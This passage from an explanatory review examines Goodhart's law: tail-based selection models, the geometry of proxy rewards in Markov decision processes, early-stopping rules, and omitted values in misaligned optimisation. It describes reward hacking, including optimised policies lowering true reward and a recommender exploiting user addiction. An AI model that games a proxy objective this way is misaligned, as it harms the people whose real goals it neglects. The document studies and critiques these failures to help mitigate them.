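The approximation comes from an exact rule that holds when the goal and proxy are jointly normal. Among candidates with any given proxy value x, the average goal is x times the fraction (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). The average proxy of those who pass always rises with the cut-off, so tightening the cut-off always raises the expected goal if the fraction is positive and always lowers it if the fraction is negative. Tightening therefore cannot help at first and do harm later.

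The denominator is the variance of the proxy, which is always positive, so the proxy hurts only when c is below −a. The error then falls, on average, by more than one unit for each extra unit of the goal, so better candidates tend to score worse. This also requires b to be greater than a, since a covariance cannot exceed √(ab) in size. For example, with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −0.25. But the correlation between proxy and goal is then −0.35 before any selection, so anyone who compared the two on a sample of ordinary candidates would see that the proxy tends to fall as the goal rises.

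Majka and El-Mhamdi state the result for a greater than b, which guarantees a positive fraction but is a stronger condition than necessary. They also prove that the correlation among the selected candidates tends to zero in proportion to 1/m, whatever the covariance, as it does for independent normal variables. They call the combination of a vanishing correlation and an ever-rising goal "benign".

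They conclude that when a is greater than b, a negative covariance raises the expected goal. This is true at a fixed cut-off, but a negative covariance also makes the cut-off harder to reach. Take a = 4 and b = 1. The expected goal is about 0.8 times the cut-off when c = 0 and about equal to the cut-off when c = −1. But one candidate in 260,000 reaches a cut-off of 10 when c = 0, and one in 260 million does when c = −1. If a university admits the top 1% in both cases, the average goal of those admitted is 4.8 when c = 0 and 4.6 when c = −1.

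In the normal case, the expected goal for a fixed selected fraction depends only on the spread of the goal and its correlation with the proxy, so the usual habit of judging a proxy by its correlation with the goal works perfectly.

The straight-line rule does not require light tails. It holds for every elliptical distribution (one whose lines of equal probability are ellipses) as long as the averages exist, and some of these distributions, such as the bivariate t, have power-law tails. In those, extreme values of the goal and the error tend to occur in the same candidates, so the proxy keeps helping (or keeps hurting) however strict the selection.

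### Large errors that come from low goals

Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case pairs an exponential goal with a heavy-tailed error. The goal has mean 1, which is the starting level, and cannot go below 0. A candidate with goal G has error ξ = η·Y^(1/(β−1)), where Y is 1 plus an exponentially distributed amount with mean 1/G. Y therefore averages 1.5 for a candidate with a goal of 2, and 101 for one with a goal of 0.01. Over the whole population, the error follows a power law with exponent β and minimum η, as in the previous section.

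For a single candidate, though, the chance that the error exceeds x is

P(ξ > x | G = g) = exp(−g·[(x/η)^(β−1) − 1]).

When x is large, the term in square brackets is enormous, and a candidate has a realistic chance of such an error only if g is tiny, at most about (η/x)^(β−1). At a very high cut-off, nearly everyone who passes does so through error, so the expected goal shrinks to the same size:

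E[G | M > m] ≈ (η/m)^(β−1).

With η = 1 and m = 100, this is about 10⁻⁴ when β = 3 and 10⁻⁶ when β = 4. The goal falls almost to its minimum, and the result is a hundred times worse with the lighter tail (β = 4). This reverses the pattern for independent errors, where heavier tails were more dangerous.

A candidate's goal value determines how extreme its error is compared with everybody else's, and β determines only how large that error is in units of the proxy. In a group of 10,000, the most extreme error comes from a candidate with a goal value of around 1/10,000, whatever β is. An error above 100 is a one-in-10,000 event when β = 3 and a one-in-a-million event when β = 4, so the candidates with errors that large have goal values about a hundred times lower when β = 4.

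Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude from this that the goal falls faster when the tail is lighter. That is correct for a given cut-off, but selectors usually decide how many candidates to keep. The share of candidates who pass is also about (η/m)^(β−1), so under extreme selection the expected goal is roughly equal to the selected fraction α, whatever the value of β. If the top one in a million candidates pass, the cut-off is 1,000 with β = 3 and 100 with β = 4, and the expected goal is about 10⁻⁶ in both cases.

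In this example, unlike the one in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's sixth theorem, the harm occurs at levels of selection that people use in practice. With β = 4 and η = 1, the expected goal rises from 1 to a peak of about 3.6 when roughly the top 1.5% of candidates pass. It falls back to 1 when one in a thousand passes, and to 0.35 when one in 1,700 passes. An independent error cannot take the expected goal below its starting level, so the drop below 1 comes entirely from the dependence between the goal and the error.

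### A recommender that underestimates addiction

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a case in which the error comes from a mistaken model of people. A recommender system shows a user one item, represented by a number, in each of 100 rounds. The user's intrinsic preference is 0.2. After t rounds, the user's current preference is a weighted average of the intrinsic preference, with weight r, and all the items shown so far, with weight 1 each. If r is low, the user's preference moves quickly towards whatever the system shows.

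In each round, the user says whether they want a higher or a lower number, and the system moves by ω/t in that direction. Candidate systems differ only in the step size ω. The user is more satisfied the closer each item is to their current preference.

The proxy and the goal are the same satisfaction score, except that the goal uses the true value of r, which is 5, and the proxy uses 50, so whoever tests the systems underestimates how addictive they are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 step sizes at random and found a correlation of 0.8 between the proxy and the goal. The system with the highest goal score, 56,539, had a step size of 0.31. The system with the highest proxy score had a step size of 0.19 and a goal score of 986, which is 98% lower.

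Under their rule of thumb for independent errors, a correlation of 0.8 would have meant keeping at least the top 75% of systems, but the simulation kept only the best one in 100,000. They observe that the errors look heavy-tailed here. A single number ω determines both the goal and the error, so the two are completely dependent and none of the theorems on independent errors applies.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang claim only that this simple example suggests nobody can rule out dangerous over-optimisation, especially where there are feedback loops. They say it is not compelling evidence that Goodhart's law applies in practice. There are two reasons to be cautious about even this modest claim.

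The winner's 986 is far below the peak, but the average goal across the 100,000 systems is not reported, so we can't tell whether picking a system at random would have been better.

The published formula also does not reproduce the published scores. A system with a tiny step size would show items close to 0 throughout, and the user's preference would drift towards 0 as a result. Summing the satisfaction formula over 100 rounds gives such a system a goal score of about 366,000, more than six times the reported best, and the random draw would have included many such systems. The code probably computed satisfaction differently, so the exact figures deserve little trust.

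The broader argument that the error depends on the goal does not rely on the simulation. Developers usually test an algorithm on a fixed set of past data, but once deployed it changes the people and data it deals with. The error is then the gap between the test score and what happens after deployment. Suppose that test scores stay within a modest range, while the consequences of deployment can be extremely good or extremely bad. Since ξ = M − G, a huge positive error can arise only from a disastrous value of the goal, so the upper tail of the error is essentially the lower tail of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that the harm from over-optimising would then depend mostly on whether extremely bad or extremely good values of the goal are more common. They call this discussion speculative because no theorem supports it.

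A correlation can be a poor guide to whether optimising a proxy will help. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem* argues that optimising a proxy is useful as long as proposed improvements in it match improvements in the target, and that the correlation between the two is the wrong quantity to look at. In the simulation, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8 across 100,000 systems that nobody was going to deploy. Reducing the step size from 0.31 to 0.19 improved the proxy and ruined the goal.

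## The view that geometry decides: proxy rewards in Markov decision processes

The results so far treat optimisation as picking from a fixed pool of candidates, so the outcome depends on how the error varies across the pool. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions, starts from one way of behaving and changes it step by step towards a higher reward. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) trace the outcome of this kind of training to the limits on what the system can do. At first, raising the proxy usually raises the goal too. Once the system reaches a limit, it can raise the proxy further only by changing direction, which may lower the goal.

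### Every policy is a point in one shape

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of acting in an environment. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a probability of starting in each state and, for each action in each state, the probabilities of the possible next states. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps from the start by γ^t. A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state, and its value is the expected sum of discounted rewards.

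The occupancy measure η of a policy lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted in the same way:

η(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t · P(state s and action a at step t).

Call the true reward function r_G and the proxy reward function r_M. The goal and the proxy for a policy are then

G = Σ η(s, a)·r_G(s, a) and M = Σ η(s, a)·r_M(s, a),

where both sums run over all states and actions. A policy therefore affects the goal and the proxy only through η, and both are linear in η, as is the error ξ = M − G. Since there are finitely many states and actions, all three have upper and lower limits, and the tails that decided the outcome for independent errors play no part.

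A list of non-negative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when, for every state s′,

Σ_a η(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a)·η(s, a).

The left side is the discounted time the policy spends in s′. The right side is the probability μ of starting there plus the discounted arrivals. These conditions are all linear, so the lists that satisfy them form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents, such as a cube or a pyramid. Each corner corresponds to a policy that always takes the same action in a given state. With 10 states and 4 actions, the polytope has 30 dimensions and up to about a million corners.

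A convex set contains every mixture of any two of its points. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this to prove that the best policy under a safety limit reaches the limit if every policy with the highest possible reward would break it. If the policy stayed below the limit, mixing in a little of a higher-reward policy would raise its reward without breaking the limit.

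A reward function is also a list with one number for each action in each state, so it can be drawn as an arrow in the same space. Part of the arrow may point out of the flat region that contains the polytope, and that part doesn't affect how the reward function ranks policies. For example, adding 10 to every reward changes the arrow but raises the value of every policy equally. Karwowski and colleagues remove this part from the arrows for the true and proxy rewards, then measure the angle θ between what is left, which they call the projected angle. It is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

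### What happens at a wall

Steepest ascent always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest per unit of distance. Inside the polytope, that direction is the projected proxy reward. If θ is less than 90 degrees, the goal also rises along this stretch, by cos θ per unit of distance if the projected true reward has length 1.

The path eventually reaches a face of the polytope, beyond which no policy exists. It then follows the face in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, until it reaches another face and turns again. The path ends where no available direction raises the proxy, which is at a corner unless several policies tie for the highest proxy.

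Suppose a policy for a warehouse robot is a point (x, y) in a flat shape, where x measures how often the robot packs a parcel and y how often it scans a label. The owner cares only about parcels, so the true reward is (1, 0). The proxy reward is (0.6, 0.8), which rewards both actions, but scanning more. The angle between the two rewards is 53 degrees. The robot starts at (0.2, 0.2), where it scores 0.2 on the true reward and 0.28 on the proxy.

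The path goes up and to the right, and the goal rises until the path meets a wall at (0.62, 0.76). Four different shapes have a wall at this point:

| Limits on the robot | Goal at the wall | Final goal | Final proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| y ≤ 0.76 and x ≤ 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.21 |
| x ≤ 0.62 and y ≤ 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.17 |
| x + 0.5y ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| x + 0.5y ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1.8 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 1.50 |

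In the first case the robot runs out of labels, so only more packing can raise the proxy, and the goal keeps rising. In the second it runs out of parcels and scans labels in its spare time, so the goal stalls. In the last two cases it runs out of time. A scan takes half as long as a parcel but earns more, so the robot gives up packing time to scan. With few labels, the goal ends at 0.50, below its peak but well above its starting value. With more labels, it ends at 0.10, half its value before training.

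The rewards, the angle and the starting point are the same in all four cases. In two dimensions, what happens at a wall depends on the direction pointing straight out through it. The goal falls if this direction lies between the true reward and the proxy reward, stalls if it matches the true reward, and rises otherwise. The true reward points at 0 degrees and the proxy at 53. The outward direction is 27 degrees at the time limit, so the goal falls there, and 90 degrees at the label limit, so it rises.

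For any number of dimensions, let g, m and n be arrows of length 1 for the projected true reward, the projected proxy reward and the outward direction of the wall. The goal falls along the wall if

g·m < (g·n)(m·n).

Karwowski and colleagues give a looser condition for the goal to fall, which is that the angle between the two rewards must be larger than the angle between the proxy reward and the outward direction of the wall. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. The first row of the table meets it, since the angles are 53 and 37 degrees, but the goal still rises.

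They also prove that the proxy gained per unit of distance never increases along the path, because each new wall forces a turn further away from the proxy reward. From this they conclude that a fall in the true reward becomes more likely as pressure increases, but the proof shows only that a fall becomes possible for more of the true rewards within a given angle of the proxy. The true reward can fall along one wall and rise along the next. For example, suppose the path starts from zero in a box with sides x ≤ 1, y ≤ 2 and z ≤ 4, the proxy is x + y + z, and the true reward is 3x − 2y + z. The proxy climbs from 0 to 3, 5 and then 7, while the true reward goes from 0 up to 2, down to 1 and up to 3. When θ is under 90 degrees, this requires at least three dimensions, because in two dimensions steepest ascent turns in only one direction and the true reward has a single peak.

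### A single choice between three answers

The warehouse shapes are drawings that do not come from particular decision processes, but the same harm can occur in a Markov decision process with a single state. Suppose a system gives one of three answers, A, B or C, and then stops. Its occupancy measure is the list of the three probabilities, and the polytope is a triangle.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
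| True reward | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Proxy reward | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

The proxy correctly scores C as worthless and slightly overrates A relative to B. The projected angle between the two rewards is 48 degrees. A system that chooses at random has an expected goal value of 0.43.

Steepest ascent first moves probability away from C, more of it to A than to B. When C's probability reaches zero, the system gives answer A 53% of the time and B 47%, and the goal has risen to 0.63. From then on, the only way to raise the proxy is to replace B with A. The proxy rises only from 0.95 to 1, while the goal falls to 0.30, below its starting level.

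A small change to the proxy can reverse this result. Suppose the developers optimise a mixture of the two rewards, with weight t on the proxy and 1 − t on the true reward. If t is below 0.875, B has the highest mixed reward and full optimisation gives a goal of 1. If t is above 0.875, A has the highest mixed reward and the goal ends at 0.30. The projected angle at the switch is 43 degrees, so a change of one degree around that angle can turn the best possible result into one worse than chance.

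Karwowski and colleagues show such a switch in an example with two states and two actions. They train policies on two proxies, one of which lies exactly halfway between the true reward and the other. The goal rises and then falls only for the more distant proxy, because maximising it leads to a different corner. (Their text says that the nearer proxy has the larger angle, but their reward tables show the opposite.)

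### How often the goal falls

To find out how common these falls are, Karwowski and colleagues ran a large experiment on small artificial environments:

- square grids with sides of 2 to 14 cells, on which an agent moves between cells or waits
- grids with a cliff along the bottom row, where an agent next to the edge has a 50% chance of slipping
- environments with random transitions, 2 to 512 states and 2 to 4 actions
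- branching trees 2 to 9 levels deep, in which some of the end points lead back to the root

In each environment, they drew two random reward functions, set between 10% and 90% of the values to zero, and used one as the true reward. The proxies were ten mixtures of the two, ranging from close to the true reward to far from it. They also varied the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.99.

They approximated steepest ascent with two standard methods, because calculating it exactly is infeasible beyond very small cases. Both methods mix some randomness into the policy. One adds a bonus for random behaviour to the reward, and the other chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its long-run value. Less randomness means more pressure, so the policy ranges from completely random at zero pressure to optimal for the proxy at full pressure.

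With three answers to choose from, the two methods give identical policies. The path passes inside the corner that steepest ascent would reach, so the goal's value peaks at 0.58 instead of 0.63 but still ends at 0.30.

To measure the damage, they rescale the goal so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. The normalised drop height is the highest score reached at any pressure minus the score at full pressure. It is 0.28 in the three-answer example, where the score peaks at 0.58 and ends at 0.30.

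The experiments produced 30,400 data points, 19.3% of which showed a drop. The published counts imply 1,520 combinations of environment and settings, each with ten proxies and two training methods, so the points are far from independent. The percentage also depends on the choice of proxies, and would have been lower if more of them had been close to the true reward. The result shows that drops are easy to find in simple environments whose rewards nobody designed to produce them, but the percentage is not an estimate of how often drops occur in real systems.

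We can't tell from the other 80.7% of cases how often the goal stalls either, because the drop height is zero whether the goal rises all the way, levels off early while the proxy keeps climbing, or falls and then recovers, as in the box. Karwowski and colleagues describe the curves in one sample run as either rising steadily or rising and then falling, but they don't report how many runs levelled off. Exact stalls should be rare when rewards are random, because they require a wall at exactly the right angle. Setting many rewards to zero makes them somewhat more likely. In practice, stalls may depend much less on coincidence. The robot's goal, for example, levels off because there are no more parcels to pack.

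The drop height is also positive if the goal falls from the start, because its highest value is then the one at zero pressure. Karwowski and colleagues say that a non-zero drop height always means a rise followed by a fall, but this is true only if the goal rises at first, which is nearly certain only for angles below 90 degrees.

Most drops were small, and their sizes followed a roughly exponential distribution. In further experiments on random environments, Karwowski and colleagues varied one setting at a time, and most of their fitted lines gave an average drop height between about 0.2% and 3% of the goal's full range.

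The projected angle was the best predictor of the size of the drop, but it explained only 8% of the variation, as one would expect if the walls matter as much as the angle. With more distant proxies, the true reward also peaked earlier. Agents that gave future rewards more weight had slightly larger drops, while the number of states made no detectable difference. The number of actions had what Karwowski and colleagues call a surprisingly significant effect, but its correlation with the size of the drop was only −0.06.

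Some pairs of rewards could in principle lead to a bad result that training never reaches. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a 2022 theorem by Joar Skalse and others, who call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. When all policies are available, any two non-constant reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies identically. If two rewards are drawn as arrows with any angle other than zero between them, some direction of movement raises one reward and lowers the other. Almost every imperfect proxy in the experiment was therefore hackable, but in four cases out of five the goal reward did not end below its peak.

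### Falls from the peak and losses below the start

The drop height measures only the distance from the peak. After a drop of 0.12, the robot in the third row of the warehouse table is still much better off than at the start, but a system that gained little before its peak could end up below its starting level after a smaller drop. Karwowski and colleagues do not report how many runs ended below the starting level.

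Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, raise a similar objection to much of the theoretical literature, which compares performance with the best possible. That comparison cannot distinguish a harmful result from one that is merely less than ideal. They propose comparing performance with what would happen if nobody deployed an agent. The starting level in the experiment is instead the value of an agent that acts at random. A warehouse robot that acts at random might be worse than no robot, so a trained robot can beat it and still be worse than no robot.

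In environments of this kind, a proxy can be built so that optimising it gives less true reward than a reference policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) generated three small random decision processes and added a bonus to the true reward for three actions in particular states. It set the size of the bonus so that the policy with the highest proxy reward would be in the bottom quarter by true reward. The three resulting policies were at the 12th, 17th and 19th percentiles, compared with the 40th for a reference policy. Because the proxies were chosen to have this effect, the result does not show how often it happens by accident.

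### Stopping before the goal can fall

Developers can see the proxy reward and the path that training takes, but not the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues show that developers can still avoid a fall in the true reward if they know an upper limit θ on the projected angle between the two rewards.

Their theorem compares two policies, A and B. Some true reward within θ of the proxy reward makes A better than B exactly when

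(M_B − M_A) / ‖η_B − η_A‖ < sin θ · ‖r_M‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the length of an arrow and r_M is the projected proxy reward. The left side is the proxy gained per unit of distance in moving from A to B. It equals ‖r_M‖ times the cosine of the angle between the direction of travel and the proxy reward. The inequality therefore says that the angle of travel plus θ is more than 90 degrees. In that case there is a possible true reward, on the far side of the proxy from the direction of travel, that would fall.

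The stopping rule follows from this. Before each step, check the proxy gain per unit of distance, and stop at the first step for which it would be below sin θ·‖r_M‖. On every step before that, the goal cannot fall for any true reward within θ of the proxy. (The published pseudocode has the inequality the wrong way round, and a program that followed it would normally stop before taking a single step.)

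In the warehouse example, θ is 53 degrees, so the threshold is 0.8. The path gains 1 unit of proxy per unit of distance before it reaches the wall. What happens next depends on the wall:

| Limits on the robot | Proxy gain along the wall | Goal if the rule is used | Goal without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| y ≤ 0.76 and x ≤ 1 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| x ≤ 0.62 and y ≤ 1 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| x + 0.5y ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
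| x + 0.5y ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1.8 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.10 |

The rule prevents both falls but gives up more than a third of the achievable goal in the first row. This loss is unavoidable because the developers cannot tell whether the true reward lies 53 degrees to one side of the proxy or 53 degrees to the other. If it lay on the other side, the goal would have fallen along that wall.

Karwowski and colleagues also claim that the rule picks the policy on the path with the highest worst-case value of the goal, but their theorem shows only that some possible goal falls after the stopping point. That goal may not be the one that was lowest there, so the worst case could still improve.

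When they applied the rule to their experiment, it removed every drop but caused a large loss of true reward. The table gives this loss as a percentage for each type of environment, with ranges covering the two training methods.

| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff grids | 44% | 42–44% |
| Grids with a safe path | 41% | 36–37% |
| Other grids | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Trees | 20–21% | 9–10% |
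| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |

The average loss across all runs was about 26%. In every type of environment, some runs had a negative loss, presumably because stopping early worked better than training to the end.

For runs in which the goal would have fallen, Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line relating the loss from stopping early to the drop height. By this line, stopping early helps on average only if the drop would have been more than about 21% of the goal's range. With smaller drops, the rule usually stops so early that it loses more than it saves. The line explains only 23% of the variation, but most drops in the experiment appear to be well below 21%. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential. Its value therefore depends on how bad the worst falls are, which normalised drop height does not measure.

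A less wasteful approach is to pause training at the stopping point, gather better information about the true reward to shrink the angle θ, and then resume. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this reaches the best policy for the true reward if the developers can keep improving their approximation so that θ tends to zero. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* also corrects a proxy during training, using preferences between behaviours. It guarantees that the total shortfall over T rounds grows no faster than roughly √T, and tests this with known transition probabilities and a linear reward function.

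An alternative to early stopping is to choose the policy with the highest worst-case return over all true rewards within an angle θ of the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues show that this is equivalent to maximising the proxy return minus a penalty. The penalty is proportional to tan θ and to the size of the part of the occupancy measure perpendicular to the proxy reward, so it is larger when the proxy is less reliable. Both this method and early stopping need the occupancy measure, which takes a lot of computation in large environments. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also trains against a worst-case reward, but estimates ratios of occupancy measures with a discriminator, a model trained to tell two sources of data apart.

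Developers can also limit what the agent is able to do. Goldilocks' Law, a result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, shows that under a mild condition on the environment, some proxy lets a sufficiently constrained agent do better than the contemporary level, however little information about the true reward the designers can convey. The result guarantees only that a suitable proxy and constraint exist, whereas the stopping rule identifies a specific point at which to stop.

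### Can anyone know the angle?

The guarantee holds only if the assumed limit on θ is at least as large as the true angle. In the warehouse example the true angle is 53 degrees. If the developers believed that it was at most 25, the threshold would be 0.42. The gain of 0.45 along the time limit would exceed this, so the robot would continue until the goal fell to 0.10. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that with too small a value of θ the result can be as bad as with no rule at all. Too large a value is safe but may stop optimisation before all the safe improvement has been made. They suggest estimating θ from the method and amount of data used to learn the proxy, or directly by having experts judge the true reward.

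Commenters on the researchers' forum post about their work, also titled *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, questioned this assumption. One argued, much as readers of Thomas and Kwa had, that proxies fail in unfamiliar situations, so Goodhart's law is about generalisation rather than approximation. If a proxy is close to the goal everywhere, optimising it gives a nearly optimal result. When the British offered a reward for dead snakes, people began to farm snakes, and the number of dead snakes was no longer related to what the British wanted.

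The geometry can represent such a case. Suppose there are 100 ordinary actions, half with a reward of 1 and half with a reward of −1, and the proxy agrees with the goal on all of them. One more action, which nobody has tried, has a true reward of −10 and a proxy reward of 10. The projected angle between the two rewards is then almost 90 degrees, and fully optimising the proxy selects the untried action. With the correct angle, the stopping rule would halt training at the first wall. But anyone who estimated the angle from the 100 ordinary actions would get zero and let training run to the end. The objection is therefore strongest against the idea that developers could know θ, because to put a reliable limit on the angle they would already need to know how the proxy behaves in situations that have not come up.

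A second commenter called the assumption that reward functions are uniformly random extremely dubious. Two random vectors in many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so a general argument from random rewards would make large angles look normal. Karwowski and colleagues partly avoid this by mixing the second reward with the true one. But designers choose proxies deliberately, and such a proxy could be at a much smaller angle to the true reward than a random one, or could be wrong in exactly the states that training steers the policy toward.

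A proxy may also fail when the reward is right but the agent plans with an inaccurate model of how its actions change the environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* studies this case. A policy's value is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities, so changing the model changes the polytope itself. The paper proves that on large sets of policies, an inaccurate model almost always ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. It also shows that any such reversal corresponds to a hackable pair of rewards in the true environment.

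### From small tables to large systems

All of Karwowski and colleagues' environments are small enough to store in a table, with at most 512 states in the random ones and 196 cells in the grids. The algorithms are given the exact transition probabilities and compute policies directly from them. The number of states had no detectable effect, which gives some reason to think that drops persist in larger tables but is little evidence about systems too large for any table.

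The second commenter noted that reinforcement learning on language models is probably extremely dissimilar from climbing directly through the polytope. Training a language model adjusts the weights of a neural network, and a small change in weights can move the occupancy measure a long way in one direction and hardly at all in another. The model may also be unable to represent some policies, in which case the set of achievable behaviours is smaller than the polytope and may not be convex.

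These differences don't change the final policy if training succeeds in maximising the proxy, unless several policies tie. In the three-answer example, every method that reaches the highest proxy ends at a goal of 0.30, below the starting level. The differences do affect the height of the peak and how much pressure it takes to get there. They also affect the guarantee that early stopping avoids a fall, because the stopping rule uses the distance each step covers in the space of occupancy measures, and nobody can compute that distance exactly for a large language model.

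## The view that harm is the normal outcome

The accounts based on tails and geometry treat harm as one outcome among several. Thomas and Kwa advise optimising freely when the error has a light tail. Other writers expect that optimising a proxy hard enough will normally leave people worse off. They point to the resources a proxy shares with whatever it leaves out, the way machine-learning models overfit, and how much a very capable system could change.

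### Values that the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world but can describe only some of them to a machine. More of any attribute is better, but all of them draw on one limited resource. The machine increases the attributes the person described, and nothing stops it from using up the others to do so.

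Suppose a town council spends a share x of its budget on roads and a share y on parks, so that x + y ≤ 1. Residents value both, with diminishing returns, and the goal is G = √x + √y. The government judges the council only by its roads, so the proxy is M = x. The council starts with 0.1 on roads and 0.5 on parks and leaves the rest unspent, so G is about 1.02.

The council first puts its unspent money into roads, and the goal rises to 1.41, when roads and parks each get half the budget. After that, any extra money for roads has to come from parks. Once roads get the whole budget, the goal has fallen to 1.00, slightly below its starting level. The table compares this case with three variations.

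| Case | Goal at the start | Peak | Goal at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money moves freely | 1.02 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| Money moves freely, but the council starts with 0.1 on each | 0.63 | 1.26 | 1.00 |
| The council cannot touch the 0.5 for parks | 1.02 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Money moves freely, and the goal is x + y | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the council cannot turn parks money into roads, the goal stays at 1.41, but the proxy also stops rising there. The last row is a stall in the strict sense, because the proxy keeps rising while the goal stays level. This happens only because a pound does exactly as much good in parks as on roads, however the council has split the budget. With diminishing returns, each further pound moved from parks to roads eventually does more harm than good. In this model, therefore, the goal normally declines from its peak and stalls only by coincidence. The decline need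 not take the goal below its starting level. The first two rows differ only in where the council started, and in the second the goal ends well above its starting level even though the council has closed every park.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove the general version of the first step. If the process settles down, every attribute that the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the machine could lower it a little and use the freed resource to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. The proof assumes that every attribute uses up the shared resource and that the machine can move that resource between attributes.

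### How low the omitted values can go

In their introduction, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually makes the person arbitrarily worse off, whatever the starting state. Their theorem is narrower. It assumes that, for any given level of utility, the feasible states that reach at least that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, if the world moves far enough in any direction, it becomes either infeasible or very bad. Under that assumption, optimising the proxy leaves the person's utility below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

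That last condition matters a lot. Suppose the council can also sell park land to pay for roads, which makes y negative. Negative numbers have no real square roots, so let the goal be 2 − e^(−x) − e^(−y), which also has diminishing returns and meets the theorem's assumption. The council starts from the same point as before, where this goal is 0.49, and the goal's peak is 0.79.

- If y cannot go below 0, the goal ends at 0.63, which is better than at the start.
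- If y can fall to −1, the goal ends at −0.85.
- If y can fall to −3, the goal ends at about −18.

The theorem covers all three cases, but only the last two do harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example does not produce unlimited harm either. A recommender system has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The goal is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. If the proxy is the sum of those two, the system ends with about 7.1 on each and zero on the others, so the goal is 14.1 compared with a best possible 20. That is a loss for a system that started at 16 and a gain for one that started at 12. The goal cannot fall further because negative numbers have positive squares, so pushing well-being below zero would use up part of the 100 instead of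 freeing more for the proxy.

In the forthcoming philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives two reasons to reject the theorem's assumption as an explanation of harm. It is too weak, because a lower limit on an omitted attribute can prevent harm, as in the first case above. It is also too strong, because it rules out any goal that has a worst possible value. For instance, if nothing is worse than an empty world, the assumption fails, but optimising a proxy can still do harm.

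Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and that every achievable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the current one. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. Actual Balance holds if no quantity of papers could make up for research of the lowest possible significance. Full optimisation drives omitted attributes to their minimum, so when Actual Balance holds, the goal must end below its starting level.

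This explains harm better, but the condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. Most of the argument is now about whether the present state is balanced in this way. With the square-root goal, the council meets the condition in the first row of the table (1.02 against 1.00) but not in the second. If every affordable starting point were equally likely, two thirds would meet it. But councils don't choose their budgets at random, and a neglected system with a lot of unspent money is more likely to gain from a crude target than one that people have spent years balancing.

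Neth also stresses that these results concern only the long run. In the first row, the goal doesn't fall below its starting level until parks get less than about 0.06% of the budget. A government that stopped before that point would leave residents better off than before.

The long-run loss can also happen at once. So far, the council has spent all the money it took from parks on roads. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that a machine could instead raise the proxy by destroying a large amount of an omitted attribute to gain a tiny amount of an included one. The only guaranteed way to avoid a loss from such a machine is to switch it off immediately. They therefore go on to assume that the machine wastes nothing.

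Under that assumption, the person can keep most of the gains by changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the value of a little more of it, divided by what it costs. The proxy should include the attributes with the highest sensitivity, and the person should revise it as the ranking changes. In the council's case, roads start with a sensitivity of 1.58 and parks with 0.71, so roads are the right target at first. The sensitivities become equal when each gets half the budget. The goal peaks at that point, so the government should drop the target there. Neth replies that anyone who could measure the sensitivity of every attribute would hardly need a proxy. Neth more modestly suggests stopping whenever things seem to be getting worse, but this can be hard to judge when effects are delayed or have other causes.

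### Overfitting

Machine learning provides a second reason to expect harm. Developers train a model to score well on a fixed set of examples, as a proxy for their goal of good performance on new ones. The training score and performance on new examples both improve early on. Later the model starts to overfit, meaning that it learns accidental patterns in the training examples, and its performance on new examples often gets worse while its training score keeps improving.

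Some people extend the pattern to society in general and call it the strong version of Goodhart's law. They argue that as people pursue a proxy more efficiently, results on the real goal eventually become much worse than if nobody had tried. For example, better tracking of test scores would at first improve schools and then leave pupils less well educated than before.

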